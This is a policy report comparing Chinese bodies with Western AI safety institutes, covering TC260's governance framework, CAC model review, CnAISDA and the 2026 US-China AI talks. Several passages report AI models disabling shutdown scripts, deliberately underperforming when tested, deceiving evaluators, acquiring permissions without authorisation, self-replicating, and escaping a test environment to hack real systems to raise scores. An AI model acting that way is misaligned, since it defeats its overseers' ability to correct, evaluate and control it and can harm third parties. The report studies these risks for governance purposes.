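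Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and indirect effects on society. It put loss of control in the last group, with unemployment and the electricity use of data centres. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a declaration and the second, released on 15 September 2025, as an instruction manual. Version 2.0 added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and measures such as emergency off-switches and ways to return to an earlier version of a model. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the change in thinking a "major leap".

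TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, keeps the principle and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It also calls for research into shared international rules on catastrophic risks. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, possibly beyond what people can predict or control.

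The inherent risks now include unwanted behaviour by the model itself. For example, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. One panel describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were in a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. This very probably refers to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July, two months before the release.

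Foreign institutes would recognise most of these concerns, but they would be less likely to list export controls as a safety risk. Version 3.0 does so, accusing "individual countries" of cutting off supplies of chips and software.

The framework is still not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies, in an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies may therefore follow it to stay on good terms with the CAC, which guided the drafting. The CAC's data and technology support centre was among the bodies that worked on the text, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

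Wang Zhiwei, an official at the same support centre, said regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported these remarks three days after the framework's release. Another official quoted there said the intended system would combine company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

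TC260 has at least planned standards for some of its concerns. In January 2025 it published a draft list of 24 existing and future standards, which Concordia AI examined. The planned standards covered loss of control, alignment and agent safety, and included a guide to building safeguards against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had started writing it. The number of finished tests for these risks would be a better measure of the committee's progress than another version of the framework.

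### Other standards groups

Another SAC committee, TC28/SC42, has specialised in AI since March 2020. Its work has mostly concerned terminology, model compression, biometrics and the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. The China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA) has published a standard on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. Elmgren and Guest rank both groups below TC260, the cybersecurity committee, as potential partners because so little of their work overlaps with that of the British and American institutes, though they think this could change.

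CESA is easy to confuse with CESI, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry. CESI is not among the recommended partners, but it deserves more attention. It is listed first among the drafting organisations of both the February 2024 guidance and the final standard, and Yao Xiangzhen is listed first among the individual drafters of both. Elmgren and Guest advise foreign institutes to seek out the people at TC260 who have worked on AI safety, and these lists of drafters are a good place to look.

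The industry ministry also set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. Its draft plan of March 2025 included standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), risk classification and agents, to be finished within two to three years. These industry standards rank below national ones, but a foreign institute that talks only to TC260 could miss them.

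### Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance

Tsinghua University founded the institute in 2020. It is the clearest example of a policy body in the survey because it publishes policy research and organises meetings but does no technical research. Its researchers have written about China's rules for algorithms, the lessons of the EU's AI Act and American policy towards China. Some of their work is about promoting the Chinese AI industry.

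Its influence comes mainly from its leaders. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the dean, Xue Lan, as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. It explains that Chinese academics often bring senior leaders policy ideas, technical knowledge and news of foreign debates. Xue also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Fu Ying, the honorary president, has spoken about severe risks many times.

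Xue and Fu's access does not prove that they have influence. TC260's growing attention to loss of control is consistent with what they have been saying for years, but well-publicised incidents with American models could also explain much of it.

The institute holds the International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance every year. In 2023 the speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft president Brad Smith. People from Anthropic and Chinese experts such as Zhou Bowen took part in a session on the safety of frontier models.

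Fu and the institute's vice dean, Xiao Qian, also take part in track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. The best known is between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Fu and Xiao have roles. It had reached its tenth round by July 2024. Participants have discussed AI in weapons and in the control of nuclear arsenals, agreed on a glossary of AI terms, and suggested topics for the official talks between the US and Chinese governments.

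The glossary is useful because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and two delegations could otherwise agree on a sentence but understand it differently. The dialogue helps prepare for official talks, though none of its participants can commit a government to anything.

### Is a policy institute a counterpart?

The argument for counting the Tsinghua institute is that it has repeatedly worked on cooperation, one of the three core functions, and that its leaders' ties to officials give it a government link. Excluding it only because it has no laboratory would also be inconsistent, since the international network accepted Japan's institute as a founding member, and that institute was a policy body for its first two years. A foreign institute that wants to know how Chinese officials think about frontier risks would probably learn more from Xue than from an engineer who runs benchmarks.

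The argument against counting the Tsinghua institute as a counterpart is that an AI safety institute has technical staff and a government mandate, and the Tsinghua institute has neither. Japan's institute at least belonged to the state. The Tsinghua institute could not run its half of a joint test, or promise that a Chinese ministry would act on the result. Its role in organising the dialogue does not make it a counterpart either, since Brookings helps to organise the same dialogue and is not considered America's AI safety institute. Elmgren and Guest concede that the Tsinghua institute is less like an AI safety institute than some of the other bodies they describe.

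Xue's institute is a functional counterpart to the AI safety institutes only in international cooperation. Critics of the comparison describe the institute accurately, but that doesn't make it a poor partner. British or American officials could reasonably ask it to host a meeting on loss of control, as long as they invited testers from other organisations.

### The CAC's review before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began as an office for controlling online content and is still China's main internet censor. It became the country's leading AI regulator through reorganisations and its own efforts to expand its role. In July 2023, it and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are the legal basis for its review of those services.

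The developer builds the question banks, tests its training data and model, and submits a report when it files for approval. The CAC or one of its local offices then reviews the model and can keep it off the market. In the February 2024 guidance, companies that build a service on someone else's model were also told to choose one that had already been through the filing process, which gives the makers of those models a reason to file too.

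The process differs from the British institute's pre-deployment testing in almost every respect:

| | CAC review | UK institute's testing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | an agreement with a developer |
| Who runs the main tests | the developer | the institute's staff |
| Main question | does the model produce forbidden or harmful content? | could the model do something dangerous? |
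| Who decides on release | the CAC | the developer |

The review depends on a service's influence over the public, so it can miss dangerous models that the public doesn't use. A company could build a model with exceptional hacking abilities and keep it for its own staff. A Chinese model that escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, would also be outside the standard's definition of a generative AI service.

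Elmgren and Guest think that if China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help to develop biological weapons, the CAC would probably make the decision. The standard's 31 risks include content that endangers national security, which would give the CAC some basis for blocking a model that provides instructions for making a weapon. A tendency to self-replicate is much harder to detect with written questions, so the CAC would need results from tests like Shanghai AI Lab's, which the standard doesn't require.

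The rules and plans of 2025 and 2026 have narrowed this gap only on paper. In February 2025 the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. But the national standard that followed two months later has no test for loss of control, and TC260's framework, which discusses the subject at length, is not binding. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had not hurried to write further binding rules after those on generative AI, and was using the framework's annual updates to maintain its influence.

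### An undesirable partner with the most power

Elmgren and Guest give three reasons why the British and American institutes would probably not want the CAC as a partner. Democratic institutions may be reluctant to work with a censor. Technology or information that the CAC gained from them could contribute directly to human rights abuses. The CAC is also a regulator, unlike the two institutes.

The danger of contributing to abuses is the most convincing of these. A classifier that recognises requests for nerve agents works much like one that recognises criticism of the Communist Party, and the same method can make a model refuse to respond to either. Foreign testers could not control how the CAC used what they taught it.

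The CAC's status as a regulator is a weaker objection, since the EU AI Office also regulates and the British and American institutes work with it in the international network. Reluctance to deal with a censor is reasonable but hard to maintain consistently, because the CAC guides work on the framework by TC260, the body Elmgren and Guest recommend for talks on standards. An institute that discusses testing rules with TC260 should assume that the CAC will hear about it. It can still limit the harm by keeping to subjects such as sample sizes and the reporting of results, and by not sharing tools for filtering content.

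China gave the job of approving chatbots to the CAC because it already approved online content. This gave the CAC power over releases but also made it unsuitable as a partner, since it focused on what a chatbot might say. Britain started with people who wanted to know what a model could do, but gave them no authority over its release. The EU AI Office is a milder example of the same pattern. A search for the Chinese body most like the British institute would therefore find Shanghai AI Lab, which has no power to block releases, and miss the CAC.

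The difference between technical bodies and regulators matters most in an emergency. If British testers found that a Chinese model could copy itself across the internet, people at Shanghai AI Lab would understand the warning, but only the CAC could keep the model off the Chinese market. The British institute could reach the regulator without a partnership, either by publishing the finding, as it did with Kimi K3, or by asking diplomats to pass on the parts too dangerous to publish.

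## China's official institute: the China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents abroad as its AI safety institute, is a network of eight existing institutions rather than a laboratory or regulator. The institutions launched it in Paris on 11 February 2025. CnAISDA mostly holds meetings, though several of its members test models under their own names.

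### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's launch was an official side event of the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) organised it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue Lan, I-AIIG's dean, introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent China in dealings with other countries' institutes. More than 60 experts took part and over 140,000 people watched online, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

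Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, made the same claim at another event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The article also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing ever more powerful ones could be catastrophic. According to Singer and colleagues, Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their faults are also easier to find. The argument is serious, and it also suits China, which has many of the leading open-source developers.

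CnAISDA also presented a document with six proposals. Under these, the United Nations would be the central forum for AI governance, and the world's safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. CnAISDA also calls for scientific agreement on red lines, cooperation against terrorists' use of AI, expert panels to assess risks, and help for developing countries. In one proposal, it asks for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. That is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of openness, because nobody can recall a model's weights once the public has downloaded them.

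In its stated concerns, CnAISDA is closer to the original British institute than some of its contemporaries are. Its document refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control.

### An association in English, a network in Chinese

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association" and puts safety before development. Singer and colleagues suggest that the organisers wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, and perhaps to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The pairing is unsurprising because balancing security and development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, as DigiChina's *What do we know about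 China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes.

The English and Chinese versions of the launch document differ in similar ways. The English text mentions countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", and the Chinese text adds development. The English text also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten humanity, while the Chinese text calls only for early warnings. A threshold is a stronger commitment because someone has to set it. Loose translation could explain both differences, but in both cases the English is closer to what a foreign safety institute would hope to read.

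The organisers had not settled on an English name by the launch. I-AIIG's report uses both word orders, and Fu's article calls the body a "Network".

Chinese state media covered the launch extensively, according to Concordia AI. But AI Frontiers found in autumn 2025 that CnAISDA's website was still only in English, so it would have offered little to Chinese developers looking for safety guidance.

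### The rival bids

Zeng Yi, who now directs the Beijing city institute, announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June 2024. Araujo and colleagues doubted its standing, partly because of its weak links to the government.

Interest in an official institute was growing. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference that month, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to comments by MIT professor Max Tegmark. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for an AI safety supervision system but did not specify which risks it should cover. Many observers nevertheless expected a national institute that would test frontier models.

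Several groups seemed to want to be China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. New institutes opened in Shanghai and Beijing, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to an AI safety institute. A website with the same name in Chinese existed by that month, but DigiChina found no people or organisations named on it. In late October and early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its counterpart.

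The official body has the name shown on Zeng's slide, but it is based at Tsinghua, which provides its address and telephone number. Neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor the Shanghai institute is a member, and Zeng takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The arrangement looks like a compromise between the rival groups, although the negotiations behind it remain private.

When it started, CnAISDA had no Chinese website and no record of projects, two weaknesses that observers had also seen in Zeng's earlier network. Its advantage was the backing of well-known member institutions and, as an official later confirmed, of the government.

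### Members and leading figures

The eight members are of three kinds:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

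CCID is the surprising inclusion because it has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and part of its work serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, as it seems to do for industry associations, or may represent the interests of industrial development. CCID's head was a notable participant in CnAISDA's main public session in 2025, which suggests that its role is more than administrative.

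Before the launch, DigiChina found ten experts listed on the website, but no director and no description of each expert's role. Fu has been the main public spokesperson, though Singer and colleagues found no mention of Fu on the site. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao is the most outspoken of the leading figures. At a 2024 Shanghai conference, Yao said of very powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks, and Xue chaired the advisory body behind 2021 ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control.

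The website also features people who are closer to the testing: Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. Xu was a senior author of the 2025 study of catastrophic decisions by AI agents. A foreign institute that approached CnAISDA could therefore meet people who understand tests for loss of control, even if CnAISDA has no such tests of its own.

These people are not typical of Chinese AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote after visiting Shanghai in July 2026, says that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

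### Why China chose a network

Singer and colleagues based their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. In their view, a network meant that the government did not have to choose one institution among several with overlapping claims, that China could join international talks without putting new requirements on its own developers, and that the party could decide later who should regulate frontier models. Networks were also no longer unusual, since Canada, France and India had already divided the work among existing bodies.

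Five days before the launch, DigiChina wrote that China had attended every AI safety summit but did not belong to the international network, though some Chinese experts had joined the network's San Francisco meetings as individuals. It listed three explanations for China's absence that observers had discussed privately: the Chinese bureaucracy was slow, the organisers wanted like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Whichever is right, a coalition of existing bodies was a quick way to have something to present in Paris.

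According to Paul Triolo, who co-wrote *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Beijing often relies on overlapping institutions instead of one independent agency, in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology as well as AI.

That habit explains why a network would seem natural to Chinese officials, but not why this one had no visible staff or budget. Canada's institute also works through existing organisations, but it started with C$50 million. Singer and colleagues' explanation fits better, because a body that mainly represents its members abroad needs little money and no laboratory.

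### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's first major public activity after the launch was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety, according to Concordia AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before.

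The main product of the session was a new version of the 2024 safety commitments from CAICT's industry alliance. Companies also promised to take part in international dialogue and to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which the text does not define. The new version dropped an earlier reference to research on agents and robots. CAICT and its alliance published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company does.

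Accounts of who signed are hard to reconcile. Concordia AI counted five new companies in addition to the original 17, which included DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The website may list every company that has signed either version.

CnAISDA held other panels at the conference, on subjects such as the systemic risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify agreements. In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own.

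Little is publicly documented from the following months. China sent a smaller delegation to the Delhi summit in February 2026 than to Paris, and IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes its presence as more muted. I-AIIG (2026) reported that it took part in the working groups and side events there under its own name. Leading figures from the members also build separate international channels. In 2025, for example, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University launched an International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, according to the Liu Chao Lab website.

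CnAISDA's next well-documented event was a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, held on the evening of 18 July 2026 at the World AI Conference. Yao opened the meeting by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei about safety benchmarks, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab about a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is.

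More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) does not say whether any of them worked for an AI safety institute, so the meeting is weak evidence of contact between CnAISDA and its counterparts.

I-AIIG still listed the same eight member institutions and named no director or secretariat. It described CnAISDA's plans more broadly than the organisers had in Paris, saying that the association would continue research on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards as well as dialogue. Published accounts of CnAISDA's work describe no model test, technical standard or joint exercise with a foreign institute under its own name.

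CnAISDA has not become prominent in specialist coverage either. None of the headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter from May to October 2026 names it, though they cover new export controls on AI, TC260's framework and the talks between China and the United States. But headlines omit a lot, and an organisation that meets behind closed doors will appear in few of them.

### Influence with China's leaders

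Singer and colleagues cite statements by senior Chinese figures as signs that CnAISDA's group may be influencing the leadership. In March 2025 the Chinese ambassador in Washington said AI could open "Pandora's box". In April the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

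The link between CnAISDA and the leadership's interest in AI safety is weak, although the timing fits. According to Concordia AI, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. Zheng first spoke publicly about frontier safety at the 2025 conference, where he warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. The leadership's interest also predates CnAISDA. The Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision seven months before CnAISDA's launch. The government added AI to its national emergency plan two weeks after the launch, too soon for CnAISDA to deserve much credit.

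CnAISDA's leading figures have access to senior officials. Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter, and in July 2025 Yao joined the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary, a Politburo member. Xue advises the State Council. But Yao, Xue and Fu, its three best-known figures, all had this standing before CnAISDA existed, so they probably brought it more influence than it gave them.

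In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference for the first time. Triolo called his remarks on safety groundbreaking and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech thought it was not yet clear whether such signals would speed up safety research or bring tighter regulation, and Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. CnAISDA's members may have changed how China's leaders talk about AI, but they have not yet changed most of what the country's regulators check.

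### Representative or coordinator?

CnAISDA looks very different depending on whether its members' work counts as its own:

| Criterion | CnAISDA itself | Its members |
|---|---|---|
| Function mix | international cooperation, mainly meetings | research, testing, policy advice and some standards |
| Technical capacity | no dedicated staff or budget in autumn 2025 | test platforms, computing power and teams that build large models |
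| Government link | confirmed support, but no known supervising ministry | two ministry think tanks, state-backed laboratories and leading universities |
| Policy influence | no rule or decision clearly traceable to it | advisers to senior officials |
| Independence | no findings of its own to judge by | mixed, since some build models or serve industry |

Singer and colleagues, and later AI Frontiers, describe the association as built mainly to represent China abroad. The evidence is strong, since the organisers launched it at a foreign summit, gave it an English website and said its job was to deal with other countries' institutes. AI Frontiers contrasts this role with the supervision system that the Third Plenum had called for.

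Triolo offers the best case for seeing CnAISDA as part of something larger. Triolo suggests that China's AI safety work was spread across organisations with different strengths, so foreigners who kept asking where its AI safety institute was may have asked the wrong question. Shanghai AI Lab builds testing tools, and the Beijing groups work out which risks matter and how to govern them. On this view, CnAISDA doesn't need testers, just as the office that coordinates France's INESIA doesn't need them.

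INESIA's members took part in the international network's joint tests in 2025, so foreign institutes got measurements from France. CnAISDA's members also produce measurements, but there is little sign that CnAISDA assigns the work, combines the results or sends them to anyone. Its members could have done the following work without it. CAICT published a 58-page safety report in November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, and invited companies to register for its own assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Shanghai AI Lab wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, which is not a member of CnAISDA.

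The best evidence of coordination is the July 2026 meeting, where researchers from two members presented their methods together, but that was only one evening of talks. For now, CnAISDA is a representative body with technically capable members. It would become a coordinator if it published a shared test plan or joint results. Triolo's description, which includes organisations outside CnAISDA such as TC260 and Zeng's Beijing institute, fits Chinese AI safety work as a whole better than it fits CnAISDA. Triolo also concedes that no Chinese institution has yet become an independent national evaluator. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has no known legal authority to demand other developers' models before release.

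Even as a representative, CnAISDA has limits. In March 2025 the United States put one of its members, the Beijing Academy of AI, on the Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. The listing does not forbid scientific conversation, but it will make American institutions wary of technical work with the academy. China also has a newer and more official channel for AI diplomacy, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, with the foreign minister signing for China. It concentrates on developing countries and its founders include no major Western democracy, so CnAISDA is left with the narrower job of talking to the AI safety institutes.

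### The 2024 search, checked against the membership

Elmgren and Guest's survey had described most of CnAISDA's members, as the later note on *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* points out. A stricter check is to take the nine established bodies in the survey and see which ones joined:

| Body in the 2024 survey | Recommended as a partner in 2024 | In CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | yes | yes |
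| Shanghai AI Lab | yes | yes |
| Beijing Academy of AI | yes | yes |
| I-AIIG | yes | yes, through Tsinghua |
| TC260 | yes | no |
| TC28/SC42 | no | no |
| China Electronics Standardization Association | no | no |
| Peng Cheng Lab | no | no |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | no | no |

CnAISDA includes four of the five recommended bodies and none of the other four. That is a good result for a search that relied on public sources. Elmgren and Guest found the institutions that well-connected Chinese experts later put forward as the country's representatives.

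The two lists could agree because both favour partners acceptable to foreigners, so their agreement does not confirm that these are China's best testers. Elmgren and Guest were looking for bodies that Western institutes could work with, and CnAISDA's founders needed members whom foreigners would agree to meet. Both had reason to leave out a censor and a laboratory with close military links, however capable.

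TC260 remains the obvious body to approach about standards, so its absence from CnAISDA does not count against the survey either. CnAISDA says it will promote safety standards, but TC260 writes the most important ones. The two are connected through Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

The other half of CnAISDA's members, Peking University, the Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and CCID, are not among the survey's nine established bodies. The survey deliberately left out most university groups, which explains Peking University's absence, and CCID had done so little on AI safety that leaving it out was reasonable. The omission of the Qi Zhi Institute is more serious, because the institute helped to organise the Paris launch and its researchers contributed to the 2025 study of catastrophic decisions by AI agents. A foreign tester who relied only on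 the survey's main entries could have missed a useful partner.

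## Which Chinese body to approach for which purpose

CnAISDA is China's official counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but other Chinese bodies are closer in function because they do the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute fills both roles, so a foreign tester who writes to it reaches the people who ran Zero Energy as well as the people who can agree to a joint test. In China, the same tester might write to CnAISDA to make the contact official and to Shanghai AI Lab to compare results, and would need to contact someone else if a model had escaped.

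The American and Chinese governments separated official contact from technical work even further in 2026. They agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but the officials who held the talks on this were also negotiating tariffs.

### Matching bodies to purposes

| Purpose | Chinese bodies that fit | Foreign match | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing test methods | Shanghai AI Lab, or CAICT for everyday harms | UK institute, or Singapore's for everyday harms | access to unreleased Chinese models |
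| Aligning standards | TC260 and its drafters at CESI | NIST, Japan's institute | finished Chinese tests for loss of control |
| Warning of a serious incident | a vice-premier's office, with the CAC to act and Shanghai AI Lab to advise | a senior minister's office, with testers and a cyber security agency | an agreed definition of an incident |
| Negotiating a commitment | the Foreign Ministry or a vice-premier, with CnAISDA and Tsinghua's institute preparing the ground | the White House, a finance ministry or a foreign ministry | a way to check compliance |

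CnAISDA appears only once, in a supporting role, but it could help with the other purposes by passing on an invitation or making it politically safer for a Chinese laboratory to accept one.

### Comparing test methods

Shanghai AI Lab is the best place to start because it names the models it tests and already uses Britain's Inspect software. A good first project would help defenders more than attackers, as the lab's test of agents that work with malicious code would. British and Chinese testers could run the same attacks on Kimi K2, whose weights are public, then exchange their settings and full records and look for the cause of any difference in their results.

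The US centre has the skills for such a project but is a more awkward partner. One of its duties is to assess adversaries' AI systems, so the lab's staff could reasonably suspect the centre of asking questions to gather intelligence.

CAICT and Singapore's institute are a better match, because both have tested for everyday problems such as privacy leaks. To compare results and not just test questions, Singapore would have to ask CAICT to disclose, at least in private, which model earned which score.

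Neither pairing would give foreign governments early warning about an unreleased Chinese model.

### Aligning standards

TC260's standard and the British tests measure such different things that a common pass mark is unlikely. An agreement on how to report results is more realistic. Each side could state how many attempts it allowed, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how the model did on each risk separately. Foreign testers could then use a Chinese developer's results even if they thought the pass mark too low.

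NIST would be the natural partner because its draft guides cover these choices. Japan's institute has the advantage of staff who have chaired national standards committees. Political support is mixed. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). American officials have objected to anything that sounds like global rules, but they might accept shared, voluntary technical guidance.

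On loss of control, the two sides would mostly be comparing plans.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to launch new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In early September, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A White House official responded that no such meeting was planned for mid-September. One of Reuters' sources said the Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

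The talks took place in New York on 20 September as part of a round of trade negotiations, although Reuters had expected them to be the first official discussions of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system there and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

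Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matched it on every point except the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called the technology AI. The difference matters because the Americans had not yet settled a legal definition of the term they wanted to use for the channel.

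On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Evaluating and testing models is the daily work of an AI safety institute, and it is hard to see how Treasury officials could do it alone.

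The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is less clear whether the new dialogue also held its own session. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for one.

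### Who took part

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the New York talks | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Other participant named | none | Trade Representative Jamieson Greer |
| AI safety institute named | none | none |
| Staff of the incident channel | unknown | unknown |

The three names come from China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that He Lifeng and Bessent were the leads for AI, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Technical advisers may also have attended, since neither government is known to have published a full delegation list, but nobody mentioned CnAISDA or the US centre taking part.

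The ministry also said follow-up work would stay within the trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. That explains the Treasury's role better than any expertise in AI does, because Bessent and He Lifeng already worked together and met regularly, which is most of what a new dialogue needs at the start.

A practical drawback of the arrangement is that Bessent would have to borrow testers from the US centre, which belongs to another department, Commerce. He Lifeng ranks above the ministers, so he should find it easier to call on the industry ministry's CAICT, though there is no public sign of this.

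The channel is still mostly an intention. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what a warning would contain. By 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

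### What each side loses without testers

Suppose the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese platform instead. Officials in Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers. They would have wanted to know which model was responsible, whether it was still running, what it had taken and whether anyone had told it to attack. A Treasury official could pass on the answers but couldn't judge them, or explain why a model would hack a company to cheat on a test. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche fears that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

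The Americans would have the same problem with a Chinese warning. If Beijing reported that a model had copied itself, Washington would need to know whether this happened inside a test or on the open internet. The right response to a test result is to request the test records, but a model copying itself on the open internet might call for an emergency shutdown.

Both sides also lose information between emergencies. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, but a negotiator who has never run an evaluation will miss much of it. The Chinese side loses a chance to question American measurements, because a tester from Shanghai AI Lab could ask about the settings behind the US centre's scores for Chinese models, while a vice-premier would have to accept or reject the scores whole.

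A senior official, rather than a tester, should probably send the first warning over the hotline, with named testers on both sides talking to each other within hours. The warning has to be quick, and scientists may prefer to wait until they are sure. The sender also has to be someone whom the other government will believe and who can get a model switched off.

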